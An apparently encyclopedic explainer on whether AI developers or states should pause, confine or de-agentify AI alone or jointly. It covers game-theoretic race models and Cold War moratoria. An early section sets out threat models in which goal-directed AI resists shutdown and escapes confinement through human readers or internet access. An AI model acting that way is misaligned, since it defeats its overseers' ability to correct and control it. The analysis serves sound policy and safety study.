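# Unilateral and coordinated adoption of AI pauses, confinement and non-agentic designs

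## Pausing, confining and removing agency: what it means to do so alone

Many researchers, and some of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), fear that AI systems could escape human control or give their users dangerous abilities. A developer or state with that fear can hold back in several ways. It can pause, meaning it temporarily stops training, testing or releasing AI models above some level of capability. It can confine a model by limiting what the model can reach or who can use it, during training or after release. Or it can build a non-agentic system, which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own and does not act. Each restraint has drawbacks that rivals who carry on as before avoid. Much of the debate is about whether a developer or state should restrain itself whatever the others do (unilateral adoption), or only when several rivals adopt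 the same restriction under agreed terms (coordinated adoption).

### What each restraint takes away

An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps to reach a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to the system, such as running code or using the internet. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which learns to label pictures or messages correctly, has no such preference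 unless its builders weight one label above another.

Bengio and colleagues' central claim is that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goals to escape human control in the ways that worry them most. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, so a capable agent has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its builders asked it to do. A system without goals lacks that reason, one without affordances lacks the means to act on it, and one with too little intelligence cannot find a plan that works. They conclude that removing any one of these properties would deal with most, but not all, kinds of loss-of-control risk. They treat misuse as a separate problem, since a person who wants a weapon already has a goal and can act on it.

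A pause limits capability, which in these terms is mostly intelligence. A paused developer can keep using the models it has, with whatever dangers they carry, and gains time before it builds the next one. The pause's value depends on how people use that time, for example to check whether it is safe to continue. A developer can also cap intelligence without pausing, by training a narrow system that handles one task, such as driving a car, and has little knowledge beyond it.

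Confinement limits an AI's affordances, the actions available to it, without changing its intelligence or goals. A bank does the same when it lets a trainee look up accounts but not move money. A developer can deny a model an internet connection, the ability to run code, or users outside the company. It is hard to judge how much any of these limits achieves. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model inside an isolated computing environment can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. They also warn against treating internet access as a minor affordance, because human hackers can do a great deal with it alone and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

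A non-agentic design removes goals. A weather model, for example, can forecast a 70% chance of rain but has no goal of keeping the day dry. Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system, would answer questions with probabilities. LawZero, which is developing it, aims to pursue intelligence while limiting both affordances and goal-directedness. But people can still build an agent from a model without goals. A language model that has learned only to predict human text has no goals in this sense, yet anyone can put it in a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next, carries out the answer and feeds back the result.

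### Cost to the adopter, effect on the total

Adopting one of these restraints alone, while rivals carry on, raises two questions. One is what the adopter loses, and the other is how the choice changes the total risk, meaning the chance that somebody's system causes a catastrophe. People often say that "nobody can afford to slow down alone" without making clear which they mean.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* is mostly about cost. Any company or country that slows alone, on this account, risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat, even though everyone might be safer if all slowed together. In a prisoner's dilemma each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. (Game theorists have built equilibrium models of AI races that work out when the label fits.)

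*When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that one laboratory could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a joint pause would. Anthropic writes that a lone pause would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberation that is now missing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agrees that a single laboratory's pause would accomplish little. This could be true even for a company rich enough to stop for a year.

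How much a developer loses by pausing alone can easily be out of proportion to how much the pause reduces risk. A company with a profitable search engine might pause for six months without much hardship, yet reduce risk very little because its rivals trained the same model in the meantime. A small laboratory that alone knew how to build a dangerous system might ruin itself by shelving the work, but still reduce risk considerably until someone else worked out how to build it.

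The cost also depends on the type of restraint. A developer that pauses has nothing new to sell, and its customers, investors and staff can go elsewhere. A developer that confines a finished model has already paid for the training and forgoes some or all of the income, though it may still use the model internally. A developer that builds only non-agentic systems can sell answers and forecasts but not the labour of agents, on which Bengio and colleagues see the leading companies increasingly focusing. A short and partial pause, like the one at OpenAI that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes, costs far less than an open-ended one.

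How long a developer can pause depends on its lead over the next developer, measured in capability or in months. At the end of 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot behind them. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of its index of general ability with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later the firm ranked Opus 5.5 behind Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). If Anthropic had stopped releasing models in October, it would have lost first place before the end of November.

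### Three developers, with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and an accident at one doesn't change the chance of an accident at another. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the total risk, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe, is 27.1%.

| What the developers do | Risk at each | Total risk |
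|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 10%, 10%, 10% | 27.1% |
| One cuts its own risk | 2%, 10%, 10% | 20.6% |
| Two cut their risk | 2%, 2%, 10% | 13.6% |
| All three cut their risk | 2%, 2%, 2% | 5.9% |
| One stops, the others carry on as before | 0%, 10%, 10% | 19.0% |
| One stops, the others race for its place | 0%, 15%, 15% | 27.8% |

A developer that cuts its own risk to 2% while the other two stay at 10% lowers the total by about a quarter, to 20.6%. Even if it cut its own risk to zero, the total would still be 19.0% because of the other two. If all three cut to 2%, the total is 5.9%. Each further adopter lowers the total by slightly more than the one before (6.5 points, then 7.1, then 7.7), because making one developer safer reduces the total more when the others are less likely to cause a disaster.

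If one developer stops altogether and the other two, racing for its place, cut corners until each carries a 15% risk, the total risk comes to 27.8%. That is higher than at the start, although one source of danger has gone. The lone stop reduces the total only if the rivals' risks stay below about 14.6% each. The developer who stops does not control those risks and may have no good way to estimate them. Anthropic has a related worry, saying that a slowdown that simply lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

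The front-runner's halt might instead make its rivals safer, if it eased the pressure on them or if they copied its safety methods. If each rival's risk fell from 10% to 8%, the total risk would be 15.4%.

Independence is a strong assumption, since developers train their models by similar methods and may share hidden flaws. In the extreme case, three equally careful developers succeed or fail together, and the total risk starts at 10%, not 27.1%. The total then falls only if all three cut their risk. If one developer alone cuts its risk to 2%, the total stays at 10%, because any flaw that would have caused disaster there still causes disaster at the other two.

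### Alone, together or on condition

A developer can take a middle course between acting alone and waiting for a treaty by making a conditional commitment. This is a promise to restrain itself only if named others do so too. Anthropic's essay comes close to such a commitment, since the company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The promise is easy to make because the developer gives up nothing until its rivals act. But three developers could each sincerely make it and all keep racing because each is waiting for the other two.

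*Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that when a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work. The other developers hear of it and pause related work, and all of them resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. In the loosest version, every pause is voluntary and the scheme relies on public pressure. In a firmer version, the developers agree beforehand to pause under stated conditions, and in another, a single auditor tests the models of all the developers who have agreed. Only the firmer versions are coordinated adoption in the strict sense, because in the voluntary one each developer still decides unilaterally, even though all of them respond to the same signal.

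When parties agree to a restriction, any of them can defect by continuing, openly or in secret, while the others comply. Whoever continues while the rest pause could take the lead, as Anthropic notes, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Coordinated restrictions therefore call for verification, a way for each party to check that the others have complied. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A party that adopts a restriction alone needs none of this, so it can act immediately.

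The effects of acting alone also depend on whether the adopter is a company or a state. A company can halt its own training but cannot order rival companies to halt theirs, and competition law limits what they may agree among themselves. A state can bind every developer in its territory on the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that the laboratories want roughly this from government, in the form of neutral guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A state's rivals are other states, which it can try to influence through treaties, controls on chip exports or threats.

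The same act can be coordinated at one level and unilateral at another. An American law that halted all frontier training in the country would be a joint pause for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but a lone pause for the United States, where companies and policymakers fear ceding the frontier to China, according to Axios. The United States would, however, have a larger lead over its nearest rival than a company pausing alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matches the top closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that China may lag by up to nine months. Computing power is even more unevenly distributed.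 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's supply since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Using the same invented numbers, suppose that one government has authority over two of the three developers and makes both cut their risk to 2%. If the developer abroad stays at 10%, the total risk falls to 13.6%, and that developer's risk would have to rise to about 24% to cancel the gain. The government cannot pass a law that brings the foreign developer down to 2% as well, so it has to bargain with another state. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* accordingly treats a verified pause across several countries as an arms control problem.

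## Game-theoretic models of a race between developers

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its models of an AI race treat each developer or state as a player with a few options and a payoff, which is a number for how good each result is for that player. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. These models are useful for finding out which beliefs a claim like "anyone who slows down alone will lose too much" depends on, but they can't predict what OpenAI or China will do.

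### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the players think the danger is fairly low, though Axios and many others describe it as one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, shows why with a small model of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. Two sides each choose to build it or to pause. If neither builds, both score 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *p*, and then both sides suffer a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gains some amount and the other side loses the same amount.

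In this example, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90, and the probability of disaster is *p* whether one side builds or both do. If only one side builds, it expects 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, and the side that paused expects −10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*. If both build, each expects −90*p*, because the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out.

| One player's choice and its rival's | Its payoff if *p* is 5% | Its payoff if *p* is 20% |
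|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses, the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5%, each developer does better by building, whatever its rival does. Building yields 5 rather than 0 if the rival pauses, and −4.5 rather than −14 if the rival builds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both build and get −4.5 each, although each would get 0 if both paused.

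At 20%, a player does better to pause if the rival pauses (0 against −10) and to build if the rival builds (−18 against −26), so both pausing and both building are equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag, which both prefer, only together.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the expected payoff of building alone falls to zero. This happens at *p* = W/(W + |D|), where W is the value of winning and |D| is the size of the disaster. The threshold is 10% in this example, but it would be 1% if disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two were equal. The loser's payoff isn't in the formula because a player receives it only when the rival builds. A government's fear of coming second, however strong, therefore cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's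 dilemma.

The penalty for losing the race does affect how much a government must trust its rival before pausing. At *p* = 20% and a penalty of 10, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. Raising the penalty to 40 raises that threshold to 67%. Greater danger lowers the threshold, which is only 11% at *p* = 50% and a penalty of 10.

The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If one puts *p* at 5% and the other at 20%, the optimist builds whatever the other side does, and the worried side, knowing this, builds too. Pausing would lower the worried side's expected payoff from −18 to −26 without making anyone safer, because in this model *p* is the same whether one side builds or both do.

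Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, wrote in TIME in 2023 that the winner of such a race may be the AI itself. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that seeing people race doesn't show that racing is good for them. One reader replied that a player who loses to a rival with a well-controlled AI is still at that rival's mercy. The reply is correct, and it is why building is still the better response to a rival who builds, even at 20%. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, likewise concludes that racing is a country's best strategy only under some conditions.

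Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to the United States and China. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but argue that it is a reason not to race, because even the winner would do badly. A technology that could defeat a nuclear power gives that power a reason to attack before the technology is ready. It could also overwhelm its own makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, it would give a few people more power than a democracy could check.

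Katzke and Futerman illustrate the race between two states with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, contrary to their text.) On these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that the other will, and they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the 11% threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the state would need to be more than 50% sure.

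Their paper also gives an example of how a state could reasonably build a superintelligence it fears. The state puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%, and the chance that its rival will build one if the state abstains at 20%. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision without making the technology any safer.

### Racing to the Precipice

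Developers mostly choose how careful to be, and seldom face a plain choice between building and pausing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how careful to be, and much later work starts from its model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

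Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose that the leader has chosen a safety level *s*. The laggard has two options:

- It can let the leader win. It then gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. Because it starts behind, it wins only if its own safety is below *s* − lead, so the best payoff it can get this way is just under *s* − lead.

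Undercutting pays if *s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > lead/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so it chooses lead/*e*, or 1 if lead/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The laggard meanwhile sits at a safety level of lead/*e* − lead, just close enough to win if the leader took any more care. (Less safe equilibria exist too, in which the laggard threatens a win so reckless that it would regret it. The formula picks out the safest.)

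For a lead of 0.2 the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

The middle row can be checked by supposing that the leader tries a safety level of 0.6. The laggard could let it win and expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or win at a safety level just under 0.4 and expect almost 0.4, so it would undercut the leader. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, both options would be worth 0.2 and the laggard would have no reason to undercut.

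Armstrong and colleagues then ask what happens on average, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and a number µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nothing (not even how good they are themselves), teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *e* = 1 and µ = 2:

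| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally increase the danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. An exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

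More surprisingly, disaster in this model is always least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. Full information isn't always the most dangerous case, though. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both teams know both capabilities.

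### One careful team

We can use Armstrong and colleagues' model to work out what a single team could achieve by being careful whatever the other does, though they don't do this themselves. With two teams again, a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the equilibrium has an 80% chance of disaster.

If the leader publicly binds itself to total safety, the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%, but the leader's own payoff falls from 0.2 to 0 because it loses the race to a team it detests.

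That holds only if the laggard knows about the promise and believes it. The laggard's safety in the original equilibrium was 0, and if it stays at 0, the laggard now wins without any precautions and disaster is certain. The leader's sacrifice can therefore cut the risk from 80% to 20% or raise it to 100%, depending on what the laggard believes. Likewise, in the invented example of three developers, one developer's stop helps only if its rivals don't become more reckless.

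A cautious laggard is in a much better position, because it was going to lose anyway. If it binds itself to total safety and the leader can see this, the leader can also be totally safe and still win, so the chance of disaster falls to zero. The laggard's payoff then stays at 0 when *e* = 1 and rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when *e* = 0.5. If the leader can't see the commitment, nothing changes.

Once the promise has worked, the laggard is tempted to break it. With the leader at a safety level of 1, the laggard can win by dropping to just under 0.8. The leader therefore needs verification before it raises its safety level. If a third team is close behind, the laggard's promise helps only until the leader's lead over that team becomes the limit on its safety.

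A developer could also try to lower enmity instead of changing its own safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit sharing to the same model. A laggard that will receive some of the winner's profits is hurt less by losing the race, which amounts to a lower *e*. In the table for a lead of 0.2, lowering *e* from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to the maximum. A leader can make this promise unilaterally, and the promise doesn't require it to slow down, but the laggard has to believe that a company with superintelligence would still pay.

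### Information, distance and the number of rivals

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) change the rule in *Racing to the Precipice* that the highest score always wins. In their model, a small advantage may raise a state's chance of victory a lot (a decisive race) or only a little. Decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and compete harder. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information less risky than private information, except in highly decisive races. This helps to explain why information does so much harm in *Racing to the Precipice*, where even the slightest advantage guarantees victory. The case for having AI developers reveal their capabilities therefore depends partly on how decisive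 a small lead would be.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state deploys a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may deploy while it is still behind. For a leader thinking of pausing alone, the same lead is therefore safer against a mild competitor than against a state that fears subjugation.

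*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain can hold without outside enforcement because each side values the exchange more than a race. When the rewards of being first are high, however, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

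*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources, such as money and staff, between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous if it comes. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms, or giving them ways to commit themselves, can improve matters in some circumstances.

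In all these models a disaster harms everyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), it harms only the developer that ignored safety, which made that developer faster and saved it the cost of precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how dangerous unsafe development must be before personal risk makes developers careful. In its game, two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round, for nine rounds on average. The unsafe choice earns more in any single round, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains in describing the same game, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses all its winnings at the end.

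A company that is safe throughout earns 59 if its rival is safe too. One that is unsafe throughout earns 121.6 against a safe rival, provided it survives. Against a safe rival, being unsafe therefore earns more on average until the risk of ruin exceeds 1 − 59/121.6, or about 52%. If companies can choose only between these two constant strategies, the sole equilibrium below 52% is for both to be unsafe. Between 52% and 92% the game is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium where both are safe and another where both are unsafe. Above 92%, only safe development is stable. When people played the game, those who fell behind took more risks. Since the player who is behind most needs a reason to stay careful, restraint by a leader may have a different effect from restraint by a laggard in practice as well.

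### Repeated play, and a race that ends for good

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each player does better by defecting. If the game repeats, each can punish the other's defection in later rounds. For example, suppose each player gets 3 per round when both show restraint and 1 when both race. A player that races alone gets 5, and its restrained rival gets 0. If both follow the rule "hold back until the other races, then race forever", a player that defects gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in each later one. Defecting then brings no expected gain if the chance of another round is always at least 50%.

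This arrangement works only if the developers don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, both will race in that round, because there is no later round in which to retaliate. Since holding back earlier can't prevent this, both will race in the second-to-last round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both race from the start.

A defector in a race to superintelligence may end the game permanently, in a way it chooses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers any arms control agreement unstable in a tight race because "breakout" would be too easy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him alongside the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can own them without firing them and can fire back if attacked. Ash argues that building AGI, by contrast, is the same act as using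 it. If the other side builds it secretly and controls it, he writes, "You can't suddenly build your own in retaliation."

The repeated game can include this objection. If the chance of another round is 90%, two players that always hold back each expect 30 in total. Suppose that a defection has some chance of settling the contest at once, after which the winner collects 5 a round for as long as the game lasts, an expected total of 50. A defector expects 5 now, plus 90% of either 50 (if it has won outright) or 10 (if it hasn't and both race from then on). Defecting is the better choice once the chance of outright victory exceeds about 44%. Below that, the threat of future racing still deters defection, so the objection is correct only if a defector is fairly likely to win outright.

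The value of victory also matters. If half of all outright winners lose control of their AI and end up with nothing, the prize is worth 25 on average instead of 50. The defector then expects 27.5 at most, less than the 30 from restraint, even if its breakout is certain to come first. This makes the game a stag hunt again, in which players who believe that winning is dangerous enough don't need a threat of retaliation to hold back, only confidence that the other is holding back too. Ash accepts part of this, saying that deterrence could work if the chance of doom were well above 50%. That figure is right for someone who thinks disaster is only as bad as victory is good, but too high for anyone who thinks disaster is worse than that.

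*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that restraint can work without later punishment. Two firms develop a technology whose risk grows as it advances, and a firm that stops can never restart. While the risk is low, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop no later than the point at which the danger of continuing outweighs the profit for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses little, because its rival sees this and then prefers to stop too.

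This is harder when a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. Until then the rival keeps getting stronger, and disaster may strike. If the delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. The tolerable delay can still be long. In one worked case, a continuing race brings disaster after one unit of time on average, yet a firm gains by stopping first as long as its rival would notice within about fifteen units. Disaster will probably strike before the rival stops, but racing is worth so little that even a small chance of the rival stopping in time makes it better to stop first.

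Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop. When trust is low, meaning that each firm thinks its rival is unlikely to be willing to stop, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Speeding up detection may do harm at first, because a firm can wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping on the agreed date. In an example where each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being willing to stop, a joint stop can work if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time. It fails at somewhat shorter delays, then becomes possible again, with one firm going first, when detection takes less than about 0.6 units.

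A race may also involve many steps before the decisive one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms speed up, slow down and restart at any time. A disaster still ends the game for both players. In the second model, safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, while a racing firm advances faster, at speed 1. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and a firm that paces keeps its capability level with that research. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

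The outcome depends on how the risk of racing per unit of time compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is how much faster the firms' profits grow when both race than when both pace. If the risk is below this cutoff, lasting joint pacing is impossible. The higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the risk is above this cutoff, a leader gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

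In one example between the cutoffs, with the risk at 0.9, a leader with a small lead paces alone until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. Its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start, and the slowdown provides a short period of safety. If the rival also paces after catching up, safety lasts and the leader does better than by racing.

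The threat of renewed racing can support that better result. Under this strategy, both firms pace unless one departs, after which both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, the strategy works if and only if each firm prefers permanent joint pacing to permanent joint racing. Punishment is possible because a departure gives the defector a lead that grows with time, rather than an immediate win.

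The argument about the end of the game therefore depends on how long a defector can stay hidden. If rivals see a firm's models only after a lag L, a firm that races secretly gains a lead of (1 − *g*)L, where *g* is the paced speed as a fraction of full speed. With *g* = 0.5, six months of secrecy give a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. In the middle range of risk, pacing is possible only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten it. In their model, however, a secret lead brings only higher profits. If AI improved so fast that a three-month lead were enough for permanent dominance, rivals would resume racing too late to deter a defector, as Aschenbrenner fears. The remaining deterrents would be the danger of winning and perhaps sabotage by the rival.

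### One winner, known payoffs, costly safety

The stag hunt at the start assumes that only the winner's AI matters. If a loser's AI could also cause the disaster, restraint would be much more valuable. With *p* = 20% and independent risks, two builders face a 36% chance of disaster, and each has an expected payoff of −90 × 0.36 = −32.4. A player that pauses while the other builds expects −26, so it should pause whatever the other does. With these payoffs, pausing alone is better than building once *p* exceeds about 11%, and the game is a stag hunt only when *p* is between 10% and 11%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* acknowledges this kind of effect in a reply to readers. Much of the case against pausing alone therefore depends on the belief that the first superintelligence would prevent or defeat all the others.

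Commercial competition between AI developers has no single winner at present. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell their models while the lead changes hands, so coming second is a setback but does not ruin a company. Enmity among them, as *Racing to the Precipice* uses the term, should therefore be well below 1, unless they expect a decisive final lead.

The players are also unsure of their payoffs, because nobody has measured *p* and people disagree about how good winning would be. The post notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good should stop wanting to build alone when that chance reaches 10%. But one reader points out that an executive may see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If that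 makes winning as good as disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and a 10% chance of catastrophe leaves the executive in a prisoner's dilemma. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If it instead reduced speed by only *k* units, a team's score would be *c* − *ks*. To win, the laggard would have to cut its safety to more than lead/*k* below the leader's, and the leader's equilibrium safety would be lead/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity *e* = 0.5, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. A developer can bring about this change alone by finding a way to make AI safe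 with less loss of speed and giving it to its rivals. It can't do the same for a pause, because a pause by definition slows development.

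## Earlier moratoria on bioweapons, nuclear tests and genetic engineering

Models of a race depend on assumptions about how much each side wants to win and what it believes about the other. Three Cold War episodes give some evidence about both. In 1958 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and called on the West to follow, which led to a joint halt that lasted less than three years. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. A treaty followed, but the Soviet Union was already violating it when it signed. In 1974 a few biologists asked their whole field to put off certain genetic experiments, and almost everyone complied.

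### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop and make biological weapons. He limited the United States to defensive research, such as work on vaccines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years while American and foreign journalists watched.

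The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. One stated reason, quoted by Zilinskas, was that they "lacked military usefulness", and the country still had its nuclear arsenal. Under Nixon's order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (available from the U.S. State Department), the country also kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

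Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union at first opposed it but changed its position in 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile these weapons, and the UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists 189 member states on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*. But the convention has no inspectors. It relies mainly on its members' commitments and the information they share, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains.

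The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. Some time between 1969 and 1971, its leaders decided to build a much larger programme around genetic engineering. It came to include five military facilities and nearly 50 nominally civilian institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some of its scientists altered the surfaces of germs so that ordinary tests would not detect them. Others tried to combine a bacterium with a virus so that the antibiotic that killed the bacterium would release the virus.

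The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for almost two decades, and Western governments learned its full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. In the models of the previous section, a few months of secrecy can be enough to undermine a joint slowdown. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop in 1992, but an American compliance report described by The Washington Times (2025) found that Russia's offensive programme had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one.

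Most of Zilinskas's evidence suggests that the Soviet leaders had motives other than exploiting a rival's withdrawal. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, wanted to revive a science that official ideology had crippled for a generation, and weapons were the surest way to get money for it. "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," he supposedly said. One remark does suggest that the leaders saw an opportunity. Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that large military programmes would let the country return to a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s.

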